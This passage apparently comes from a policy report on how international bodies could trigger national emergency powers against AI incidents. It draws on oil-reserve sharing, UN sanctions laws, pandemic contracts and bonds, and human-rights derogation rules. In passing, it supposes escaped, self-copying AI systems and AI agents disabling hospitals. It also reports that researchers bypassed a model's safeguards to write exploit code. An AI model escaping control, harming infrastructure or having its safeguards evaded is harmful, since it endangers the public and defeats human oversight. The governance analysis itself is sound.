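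| Supply after the loss | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Consumption allowed after a 7 per cent cut | 930 | 930 | 1,860 |
| Contribution from reserves | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Supply right (allowed consumption minus reserves) | 910 | 890 | 1,800 |
| Transfer | gives 90 | receives 90 | 0 |

Even after the cut, the two countries are 60,000 barrels a day short, which they must draw from their reserves. The importer contributes twice as much as the producer because it has twice the net imports and so must hold twice the reserves. The producer has 90,000 barrels a day more than its supply right and must pass the excess on to the importer. Although only one of the countries lost any oil, both end up consuming 930,000 barrels a day.

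### Why governments prefer looser oil releases

IEA members have never used this sharing system. Sweden asked for help under the single-country rule in 1979, after the revolution in Iran, but the IEA did not activate it. Jus Cogens (2005), a law blog, describes the treaty's triggers as rigid and explains that the Governing Board responded with two decisions, in 1981 and 1984, that let members coordinate their measures when a loss is below 7 per cent. The IEA (2011) calls these arrangements a supplement to the treaty.

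The treaty's drafters planned for a physical shortage. But according to the IEA's *Energy Supply Security 2014*, where prices can move freely, oil physically runs out only in extreme cases, and sudden price rises cause most of the damage. A 3 per cent loss of supply could cause such a rise without reaching any trigger. Selling reserves is also easier for a government than rationing petrol at home while sending oil to a neighbour.

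Under the looser procedure, the Secretariat estimates the loss, the oil companies' stocks and the spare production elsewhere, and may then recommend a joint release. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, consultation and recommendation are expected to take a couple of days. Each member's contribution depends on its share of the group's consumption. Members have released reserves together six times: in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026.

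The 2026 release followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East on 28 February. About 20 million barrels of oil a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, and the war cut exports through it by more than 90 per cent. Argus Media reported that early in the disruption the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, saw no need for joint action and called the problem temporary and logistical. On 10 March he convened the members. The IEA (2026) announced that all 32 agreed the next day to make 400 million barrels available, the largest release in the agency's history.

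The decision came eleven days after the war began, but each government chose its own timetable for releasing oil. Members in Asia and Oceania offered theirs immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to start at the end of March, according to an IEA (2026) update. Some members later raised their contributions, and by mid-October about 330 million barrels had reached the market, with roughly 100 million still to come (Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026)). A gradual release can be sensible in a long oil disruption, but a gradual response would be less sensible for an AI system that copies itself overnight.

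The automatic trigger has so far done little, but the preparation around it has been valuable. Governments could agree in March to release oil because the treaty had made them build up reserves and national laws already let them use the oil. In the United States, the president may sell oil from the strategic reserve after finding that a severe supply interruption, or the country's obligations under the IEA treaty, require it. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* gives the government powers to carry out the treaty at home.

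### Laws that put UN sanctions into effect

Sanctions laws are the most developed form of pre-delegation. When the Security Council orders sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, many governments can apply them by executive order, without a new act of parliament.

In the United States, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president restrict economic relations and communications with a target "to the extent necessary" to apply measures short of force that the Security Council has decided on. The Council ordered a trade embargo on Iraq on August 6, 1990, and President George H. W. Bush issued orders under this and other laws on August 9. He had already frozen Iraqi assets under a separate emergency law on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the United States did not have to wait for the Council.

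Australia's law, also from 1945, lets the government make regulations to carry out binding Council decisions. The regulations lapse when the decision they carry out no longer binds Australia. Britain passed a similar law in 1946, which allowed ministers to do whatever appeared "necessary or expedient" to apply the Council's measures.

After 2001 the Treasury used the broad British law to freeze the assets of people whom it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Some of them could not spend money on food without a licence. In January 2010, in *HM Treasury v Ahmed*, the UK Supreme Court struck down the main order. The Council's resolution covered people who commit or attempt terrorist acts and did not mention suspicion. The judges held that the British law's general wording did not authorise ministers to interfere so severely with basic rights. Parliament passed an emergency act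 within two weeks to keep the freezes in force. A law for AI emergencies would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it listed the permitted measures.

These laws could already apply to AI if the Council ordered states to cut off servers running an escaped system. But only binding decisions trigger them, so a recommendation or a declaration by another body would have no effect. The American law also concerns dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, so it might not let a president shut down an American company's model running in Virginia for American customers.

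### Vaccine contracts and pandemic bonds

A contract can also depend on an international decision. In 2007 the manufacturers GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter agreed with the British government to reserve production capacity for a pandemic vaccine. These "sleeping contracts" would take effect when the WHO moved to phase 6, the top of its influenza scale. Several other European countries had similar agreements.

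The WHO announced phase 6 on 11 June 2009. Its scale measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, so a mild pandemic activated the vaccine contracts just as a deadly one would have. Governments had also placed their orders on the assumption that everyone would need two doses, but one was enough for most people. Britain could end its Baxter contract early, but its GlaxoSmithKline contract had no break clause, so ministers had to negotiate a smaller purchase. France cancelled more than half of its order for 94 million doses.

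The contracts did get countries vaccine sooner. Countries without them, including most poor countries, waited months longer or relied on donations. But the contracts also made a great deal of private money depend on one WHO announcement, which added to the suspicion that the WHO had exaggerated the danger. If the contracts had also required a second condition, such as evidence of severity from the country's own health agency, governments could have reserved the capacity in June and decided on quantities later.

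The World Bank tried to avoid depending on anyone's announcement. In 2017 it sold US$320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another US$105 million of cover through derivatives. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met fixed numerical conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. For some diseases, such as Ebola and coronaviruses, the conditions included a minimum number of deaths and at least 20 deaths in a second country.

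The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 in eastern Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people there but only a few across the border in Uganda. For COVID-19, the conditions included a twelve-week wait from the start of the outbreak and a test of whether cases were still growing. The firm that did the calculations confirmed a payment on 17 April 2020, 78 days after the WHO had declared an emergency. About US$196 million then went to 64 countries, some of it months later. The World Bank did not issue a second series.

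Investors had insisted on exact conditions so they could calculate their risk. Those conditions excluded a severe epidemic that stayed mostly in one country. An AI emergency fund with a fixed trigger, such as a thousand infected servers in five countries, could likewise fail to pay out if an attack disabled 900 servers, all of them in hospitals.

### What national AI laws require and allow

The main AI laws oblige companies to report incidents to a domestic authority, under very different deadlines.

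| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities can order withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code of practice | The European Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
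| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No express power |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same developers | 72 hours | No express power |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in an area |

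The EU has the strongest powers over models. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority that finds a dangerous system can tell the company to correct or withdraw it, and can restrict it in its own country if the company fails to act. Other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object. If nobody does, authorities throughout the EU must take appropriate measures against the same system. The EU already recognises one country's findings in a similar way for toys and machinery. But three months is far too long for an emergency, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

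The AI Act also gives a limited role to findings from outside the Commission. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then examine the model and demand changes, but the alert does not oblige it to act. The panel has no link to any body outside the EU.

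California and New York rely on reporting and disclosure. Under California's SB 53, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Fines can reach US$1 million per violation. Neither state gives its office an express power to take a model offline, so an international declaration would activate few powers there.

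China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 assigns tasks to the authorities and sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, with the central government leading the response to the most severe. The plan covers AI security incidents, so the government has a chain of command for them, but it would still need other laws to give orders to a developer.

None of these laws makes a power depend on an international declaration about AI. Even the EU and Chinese laws, which could be used to stop a model, make no provision for a warning or finding from abroad.

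### General emergency laws

Governments could also fall back on laws that do not mention AI:

- The United States. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions with foreigners. An accident at an American AI company would be hard to fit into this.
- Britain. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations with almost the force of an act of parliament if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting health services or communications. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and after seven days if Parliament has not approved them. No government has ever used Part 2, even for COVID-19.
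- Australia. The National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 allows a declaration of up to three months, which mainly makes existing federal powers easier to use. Separately, during a serious cyber incident, the government can direct a critical infrastructure operator to act if the operator is unable or unwilling to deal with the attack itself.

Australia's power over infrastructure is the best suited of these to an AI intrusion. It would allow the government to give orders to a hospital or a data centre in Sydney, but not to the developer in San Francisco whose agents had caused the damage.

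### The American order against two Anthropic models

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly the developer's own government can act. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

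The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that less capable models reproduced the same results in Anthropic's tests, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global reported. The government did not share that evaluation with Anthropic in any detail, which makes it difficult to judge whether the danger justified the order.

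The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June letter as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Such letters can be issued quickly partly because, as Kessler noted, they need no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

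The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Even under that act, it is doubtful that answering a user's question counts as exporting the model. The user never sees the weights or the code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a rival who collects enough answers can train its own model on them, which comes close to taking the technology.

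Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, reported that a customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to impose the controls again. Its letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

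The order shows that one government can cut off a widely used model worldwide in an evening, and that foreign users can do little about it. A hospital in Kenya that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it without being told why or when it would return. Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

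### A model clause

Germany created a similar process for epidemics. Under a law amended in November 2020, its parliament, the Bundestag, could find that a national epidemic emergency existed if the WHO had declared a PHEIC and the disease threatened to enter Germany. It could also do so if a disease was spreading, or threatened to spread, across several German states. The finding allowed the authorities to use measures listed in the law. From March 2021, the finding lapsed after three months unless the Bundestag renewed it, and the Bundestag let it lapse in November 2021.

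A similar clause for AI might read:

1. This section applies when [the named international body] publishes a finding that an AI system is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm in more than one country, and that urgent action across borders is necessary.
2. Within 48 hours, the minister must either confirm that the evidence is credible and that this country can help to reduce the danger, or publish reasons for not confirming.
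3. After confirming, the minister may order a developer or hosting company to preserve records and give them to investigators, to search its systems for stated signs of the event, to suspend a named model or account, or to block stated addresses. The minister must choose the least restrictive measure that would work. This section authorises no other measures.
4. An order ends after 14 days unless parliament extends it, for up to 30 days at a time. It ends immediately if the international body withdraws its finding. Anyone whom the order affects may challenge it in court.

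The second paragraph gives the minister a deadline but leaves the decision to the national government. The test is whether the country can help, because the state that hosts a dangerous system may suffer no harm itself. The list in the third paragraph avoids the problem that the British Treasury had in *Ahmed*, but it makes the power somewhat less flexible. If an emergency required a measure that is not on the list, such as cutting power to a data centre, the minister would have to use a general emergency law.

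If the clause had been in force during the attack on Hugging Face, and an international body had made its finding on 16 July, the day the attack became public, American officials could have ordered every major developer to search its logs by 18 July. OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July, so the clause would have saved about two days. It would save more time in a case where the developer wasn't looking.

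The order against Fable 5 would not have met the clause's first requirement, because no outside body had made a finding. Even with a finding, the order would have expired on 26 June without a vote in Congress, four days before the department withdrew it. However, the clause would not have prevented the order unless Congress had also stopped the department from using the export law it relied on.

### Whether such a clause hands power to a foreign body

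Many constitutions restrict who may make law. In the United States, Congress holds the legislative power and can let the executive fill in details only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Critics of pre-delegation argue that delegating to an international body is worse than delegating to the executive, since voters cannot remove the body's members and a court cannot easily review its reasoning. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group asked a federal appeals court to enforce pesticide limits that the parties to an ozone treaty had agreed on after the United States joined. The court refused to treat the parties' decisions as binding domestic law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional questions about such delegation.

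Congress can pass a complete law that takes effect only if a later event occurs, even one that foreigners control. In 1813, in the case of the brig *Aurora*, the US Supreme Court upheld a trade ban that depended on whether Britain and France stopped interfering with American ships. The president was to proclaim whether they had stopped, but the ban was still Congress's own law. An international finding of an AI emergency could be the same kind of event, provided the statute itself set out the resulting powers.

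Domestic confirmation strengthens this reply. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates the contributions to a telecommunications fund, because the company only advises and a federal agency makes the decision. The international body would have a similar role under the model clause, since no company would have to act until a domestic official ordered it to.

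Requiring a national official to confirm an international decision does not satisfy everyone. A 2017 American quarantine regulation defined public health emergencies to include any outbreak that the WHO had declared a PHEIC. Texas and Oklahoma sued the federal government in 2023, objecting that this gave American authority to the WHO, although a federal official still had to decide on any quarantine. Their objection is stronger when a statute refers to whatever the international body counts as an emergency, because the body can then widen the domestic power by changing its criteria, without a vote in the legislature. Legislators can prevent this by writing the criteria into the statute, as the first paragraph of the model clause does.

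A legislature can also take the power back. In 1971 Congress allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite mandatory UN sanctions, and a federal appeals court accepted the next year that Congress had the right to do so. The imports broke the United States' obligations under the UN Charter, but the sanctions law did not prevent Congress from allowing them.

The more practical weakness is that requiring a national minister to confirm the international decision gives each government a veto at home. If an American model were causing the damage and the American minister declined to confirm, other countries could block the service and search servers on their own territory, but the developer could keep running the model. The IEA treaty suggests a partial remedy. The least intrusive measures, such as preserving records, could begin automatically after 48 hours unless the minister stopped them, while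 suspending a model would still need the minister's signature. American courts would probably scrutinize the automatic measures more closely, since no American official would have approved them. But an order to keep logs for two weeks costs a company little, and without those logs, investigators may be unable to work out what happened.

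## Abuse of emergency authority and the legal safeguards against it

A law like the model clause gives a minister power over companies and their users, and lets an international body influence when that power begins. Either could abuse its role. A government might use an international declaration as cover for something it already wanted to do, such as stopping a protest. An international body might use a crisis to claim powers that its members never gave it. Human rights treaties deal with abuse by governments in detail, but the rules on abuse by international bodies are much less developed.

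### When a government may suspend rights

In an emergency, a government can derogate from a human rights treaty, meaning it temporarily suspends some of its obligations and notifies the other parties. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), which 173 states have joined, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights set similar conditions for doing so.

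| Condition | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Proclamation | The state must proclaim the emergency officially | No separate rule, but states must respect their other treaties |
| Necessity | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same |
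| Non-discrimination | No discrimination solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | No separate rule, but states must respect their other treaties |
| Rights that states can never suspend | Life; freedom from torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive punishment; recognition as a person before the law; freedom of thought and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment |
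| Notification | To the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, with reasons, and again at the end | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, with reasons, and again at the end |

The drafters of the Covenant struggled with the first condition. *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026) recounts that several governments feared nobody could define a "public emergency" once the clause covered more than war, and that in 1952 they compromised by requiring a threat to the life of the nation.

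In 1984, legal experts wrote the Siracusa Principles to explain the Covenant's conditions. The principles are not binding, but courts and UN bodies often cite them. Under the principles, a threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify. The danger must be actual or imminent, and a government may not suspend rights "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

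The UN Human Rights Committee is the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) makes the return to normal the main aim of any derogation, in which a government temporarily suspends some of its obligations under the Covenant. The committee also expects the government to justify how long each measure lasts, how much territory it covers and which rights it affects. A government has no reason to derogate if an ordinary restriction that the Covenant already permits would be enough.

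A British case shows how courts apply these conditions separately. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention to detain without trial foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. But British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free, so the judges found that detaining only foreigners was discriminatory and unnecessary. Parliament replaced the law the following March.

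### Which governments derogate

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) counts 586 derogations by 33 states from the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. It also identifies 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a party to at least one of these treaties was in an emergency in a given year. Only about 20 per cent of eligible states derogated. Stable democracies with courts that could review the government's actions were the most likely to do so.

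The researchers argue that governments derogate with a domestic audience in mind. By telling voters and judges which rights it is suspending and for how long, a government gains some time before they object and gives them something to check its conduct against. When Britain derogated in 2001, the home secretary said that his head would be "on the block" if he got it wrong. An autocrat who can't lose an election or a court case has little to gain from such a promise.

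The study has a weakness, since it recorded whether a court could review the government but not whether it did. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a government that sends no notice is respecting everyone's rights. It may be violating them without expecting any consequences.

### What happened during COVID-19

More than 100 countries declared emergencies over COVID-19, but fewer than 30 derogated from the Covenant. Comstock examined whether the WHO influenced these derogations by comparing 190 countries day by day from January 2020 to February 2021, during which 23 states filed 102 derogations. When the WHO issued a statement, guidance or another response to the pandemic, a state's chance of derogating rose by about 30 per cent. Domestic cases, deaths and protests made no significant difference. Guatemala, the first state to derogate, cited the WHO's declaration of a PHEIC in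 its notice.

This could mean either that governments used the WHO as cover or that they took its warnings seriously and acted before the virus arrived. Comstock favours the second explanation. The WHO also said the most when the news was worst, so the figure may partly reflect general alarm, even though she accounted for global cases and deaths. A declaration does not lead to derogations by itself. Guatemala waited 40 days after the PHEIC before derogating, and none of the 44 derogations that states filed in 2014 and 2015 mentioned Ebola, although the WHO had declared an emergency over it too.

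In *Pandemic Pass?*, Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2024) used expert ratings of abuses in 139 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 to compare states that had derogated with those that had not. The clearest difference was in time limits. States that had derogated had an 86 to 89 per cent probability of having no problem with time limits on their emergency measures, compared with 66 per cent for the others. They were also 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to avoid discriminatory policies, but this difference had disappeared by June 2021. There was no measurable difference in violations of the rights that states can never suspend, although the paper's abstract suggests that there was.

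The researchers do not claim that derogating caused any of this, since a government that plans to respect time limits may also be more willing to derogate. They suggest that derogations did less to prevent abuse because ministers write the notices but police officers enforce the rules. In Angola, which had not derogated, police enforcing the lockdown killed at least seven people, most of them children. India had not derogated either, and police in Delhi used a ban on gatherings to clear a months-long sit-in against a new citizenship law that critics considered hostile to Muslims.

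Derogations may help limit abuse in countries where democracy is weakening. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry, 2024) found that these countries were more likely than others to derogate, and that those that did adopted fewer abusive and discriminatory policies than those that did not. But the study identified weakening democracies partly by their rights violations during the pandemic, so it is hard to separate cause from result.

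*Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) found that autocracies violated more rights during notified emergencies, including rights they could never lawfully suspend, while democracies showed no significant change.

### Applying the tests to an AI shutdown

Suppose AI agents have disabled hospitals in several provinces of a country, and an international body has declared an AI emergency. The government is considering four orders that would all limit people's freedom to send and receive information.

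| Order | Would it be lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model behind the agents for 14 days | Probably, without a derogation | The Covenant already allows limits on expression that are set out in law and necessary for public order or health |
| Block every AI service from one foreign country for six months | Probably not | Blocking the dangerous service would be enough, if officials can identify it |
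| Cut off the internet nationwide for a week | Only if nothing else could stop the agents | It would also cut off emergency services and the hospitals themselves |
| Cut off the internet in one city before an opposition rally | No | It has nothing to do with the agents |

The international declaration would not settle any of these questions. It might establish that the agents are dangerous, but the government would still have to show that they threatened the life of its own nation. A country whose hospitals were working normally could not derogate just because its neighbour's were not. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the Medicare portal intrusion would have come close to meeting this threshold.

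The Siracusa Principles also complicate early action. The best time to stop a stolen or escaped model may be before it has harmed anyone, when the danger is only potential. A government could still make a developer preserve its logs or suspend one account, because such limited steps need no derogation. A precautionary nationwide shutdown would be much harder to justify.

Emergency measures could also discriminate. The American order of June 2026 barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and other governments might find it convenient to restrict access by nationality too. Article 4 does not list nationality among its prohibited grounds of discrimination, but the British detention case shows that a court may still ask why a foreigner is more dangerous than a citizen who could do the same thing.

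### How the WHO got its powers after SARS

In 2003 the WHO's rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the organisation could act on an outbreak only after the affected government reported it. SARS was a new disease, and China at first denied the outbreak. The WHO learned of it from unofficial sources.

In March 2003 the WHO issued a global alert about SARS, and its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called the disease a "worldwide health threat". In April it began advising people not to travel to Hong Kong, parts of mainland China and Toronto. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) says the WHO had never received a mandate to give such advice. The WHO also publicly criticised China for withholding information, although it normally avoided criticising its members. Canada protested about the Toronto warning but also worked to meet the WHO's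 criteria for lifting it, and the WHO lifted it within a week.

Health authorities contained SARS after fewer than 1,000 deaths, and governments regarded the WHO's response as a success. In the 2005 Regulations, governments made most of the WHO's new powers permanent but added limits, such as the Emergency Committee and expiry dates for recommendations. Later directors-general also learned from this episode that members may forgive a breach of the rules if it works.

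Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen worry about an "emergency trap", in which the power to declare emergencies makes an organisation more inclined to see them. Their main evidence is the 2009 influenza pandemic. In early May, the WHO removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website's description of a pandemic. In June it declared one, which immediately activated vaccine contracts in 11 European countries. The WHO replied that the removed wording had never been part of its formal definition.

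The WHO's record since then, including its long delay over Ebola in 2014, does not show much sign of such a trap.

### Why some emergency powers last

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen later developed a theory of when international bodies keep the powers they take in a crisis. He calls the outcome a "ratchet" if an emergency power becomes permanent and a "rollback" if members or courts restrict it. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, he argues that the outcome depends on who wins the argument over whether the power was proportionate. Defenders need to show that the crisis was serious and lasting and that the measures worked. Critics do best when the fear has faded and the measures have violated individual rights, not just the freedom of states.

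| Emergency power | What influenced the argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council laws for all states, from 2001 | Fear of terrorism remained high, and the laws mainly limited states | Ratchet: the Council used the power again in 2004 |
| Security Council terrorist listings | Fear had faded, and the listings punished people without a hearing | Rollback: the Council accepted limits |
| WHO response to SARS | The measures seemed to have worked | Ratchet: the 2005 Regulations made most of them permanent |
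| WHO response to H1N1 | The pandemic was mild, and governments had bought vaccine they did not need | Rollback: more openness and other restrictions |

The United States and most other permanent members of the Security Council wanted to keep both the laws and the listings, but they succeeded only with the laws. The simpler theory that powerful states get what they want therefore doesn't explain both outcomes.

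Kreuder-Sonnen's theory rests on only six cases, and it is easier to judge which argument was convincing once the outcome is known. Persuasion also may not have been the only reason the listings were rolled back, since a court had the power to stop EU members from carrying them out. Still, the theory suggests that if an international body ordered governments to report AI incidents, it might keep that power for decades. If it cut off named people or companies without a hearing, its power would be more likely to be challenged in court.

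### Yassin Kadi and the Ombudsperson

In 1999 the Security Council created a list of people and groups connected with the Taliban, and it later extended the list to al-Qaeda. Any member of the Council could propose a name. If no other member objected, every state had to freeze that person's assets and stop them from travelling. The Council gave no reasons, held no hearing and set no end date. A Canadian judge later compared a listed man's position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of.

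The Council's committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001. The EU froze his assets, and he challenged the freeze in the EU's courts. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it could barely examine a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court disagreed. It held that EU law had to respect fundamental rights whatever the Council had ordered, though it did not claim any authority over the Council. The court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because he had not been told the evidence against him and had no effective way to contest it. It gave the EU three months to correct the fault.

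The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. In July 2013 the EU's highest court confirmed that judges must check whether enough evidence supports at least one of the reasons. By then the case mattered mainly as a precedent, because the UN committee had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, almost eleven years after listing him.

The judgments meant that EU members might have to choose between obeying their own courts and obeying the Security Council. In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. The first, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, could only report on a case, and a single committee member could still keep the person on the list. In June 2011 the Council changed the rule so that if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list after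 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep the name or one of them takes the case to the Council.

In the first ten years of the Ombudsperson's office, most completed requests ended in removal from the sanctions list, and the committee never overturned a recommendation. But the office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and people on most other UN sanctions lists have no equivalent. The Council also left the post vacant for almost a year after the second Ombudsperson resigned in 2017.

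### The reverse veto

If the Security Council adopts sanctions without an end date, they last until it votes to lift them. A single permanent member can therefore use its veto to keep them in force against the wishes of the other fourteen members, which lawyers call the reverse veto.

The best-known example is the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, which had no end date. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or lift them, partly because of the suffering of Iraqi civilians, but the United States and Britain disagreed. The Council ended the trade embargo only in May 2003, after those two countries invaded Iraq.

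An end date creates the opposite problem, because one permanent member of the Security Council can then end the measures by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on people who threatened the peace process in Mali, and the sanctions ended although 13 members had voted to continue them. The drafters of a resolution therefore have to decide whether it would be worse for the measures to last too long or to end too soon.

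Suppose the Council ordered all states to block a Chinese company's AI model after its agents had attacked power grids. If the order had no end date, the United States could keep the model blocked for years after the company had fixed it, which would benefit American competitors. An end date would prevent this, but China could then stop a renewal while the agents were still active. A limit of perhaps 60 days still seems better, because governments could use that time to prepare their own measures against a continuing danger, whereas they could do little about an order they could not end.

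### Which safeguards have worked

Expiry dates work best when renewal is difficult. Under Peru's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 60 days unless the government renews it. Peru filed 264 of the 586 derogations that Hafner-Burton and colleagues counted, which suggests that renewal had become routine. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France's parliament extended a state of emergency six times before it ended in 2017, and then moved some of the powers into ordinary law. The WHO's temporary recommendations also have time limits, but it was still issuing them on polio more than a decade after it declared an emergency in 2014.

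Separating the body that declares an emergency from the one that uses the powers is an old idea in constitutional law, but international bodies have hardly tried it. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest that a group of member states could declare a health emergency and leave the Director-General to choose the measures. The Director-General would then have less reason to exaggerate, but the process would probably be slower. Another way to separate the roles is to make a national power depend on an international finding. The body that makes the finding gains no power over companies, and the minister cannot start the process alone. A minister could still misuse a genuine emergency, as the police did in Delhi.

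Published reasons are useful only if someone can test them. Some derogation notices run to several pages and others to only a sentence or two. Of the 115 pandemic notices that Chaudhry and colleagues examined, 15 named no specific article. The summary of reasons given to Kadi achieved little until a court demanded the evidence behind it. In an AI emergency, some of the evidence could help attackers, so judges might need to see it in private.

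Independent review has the best record, but it is usually slow. The British detainees waited about three years for their judgment, and Kadi waited almost seven for his first victory. Rulings that slow would come far too late to end a government's two-week suspension of an AI service. Courts can be faster. When Zimbabwe's government shut down the internet during protests in January 2019, the High Court ruled within a week that the minister had no legal power to give the order, and access returned. International tribunals are a weaker check on governments. According to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, they usually accept a government's claim that an emergency exists, though they often question whether its measures were necessary.

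People harmed by the abuse of emergency powers have rarely received compensation. In 2020 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that Togo had unlawfully shut down the internet during protests in 2017, and it awarded damages to the plaintiffs. International bodies do not normally pay for their mistakes. The UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts, and the WHO has no fund for countries that lose trade or tourists because of its warnings. A national AI law could compensate businesses and users who lose a service because of a mistaken order. The cost might make a minister hesitate in a real emergency, but the law could cap the payments and exclude any developer whose negligence led to the order.

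## Proposals for declaring an AI emergency, and the case against them

Since 2024, researchers, lawyers and policy institutes have published plans for responding to an AI emergency. Most describe what governments should do, and some define the events that should start a response. Few name the person or body that would decide an emergency had begun.

### Plans that rely on the UN or the WHO model

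In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a December 2025 *TIME* article, Jon Truby calls for the UN to oversee preparations. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any single country to handle. This resembles the definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), but Truby also includes events in which AI is only a suspected cause. He expects the first signs to look like an ordinary outage, and proof that AI was involved might never come.

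Truby's plan includes agreed triggers, a severity scale, shared incident reporting and emergency messages over authenticated radio. Governments would list measures in advance, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. A "global co-ordinator" would bring everyone together, but Truby doesn't say which UN office would provide the coordinator or whether that person would also declare the emergency.

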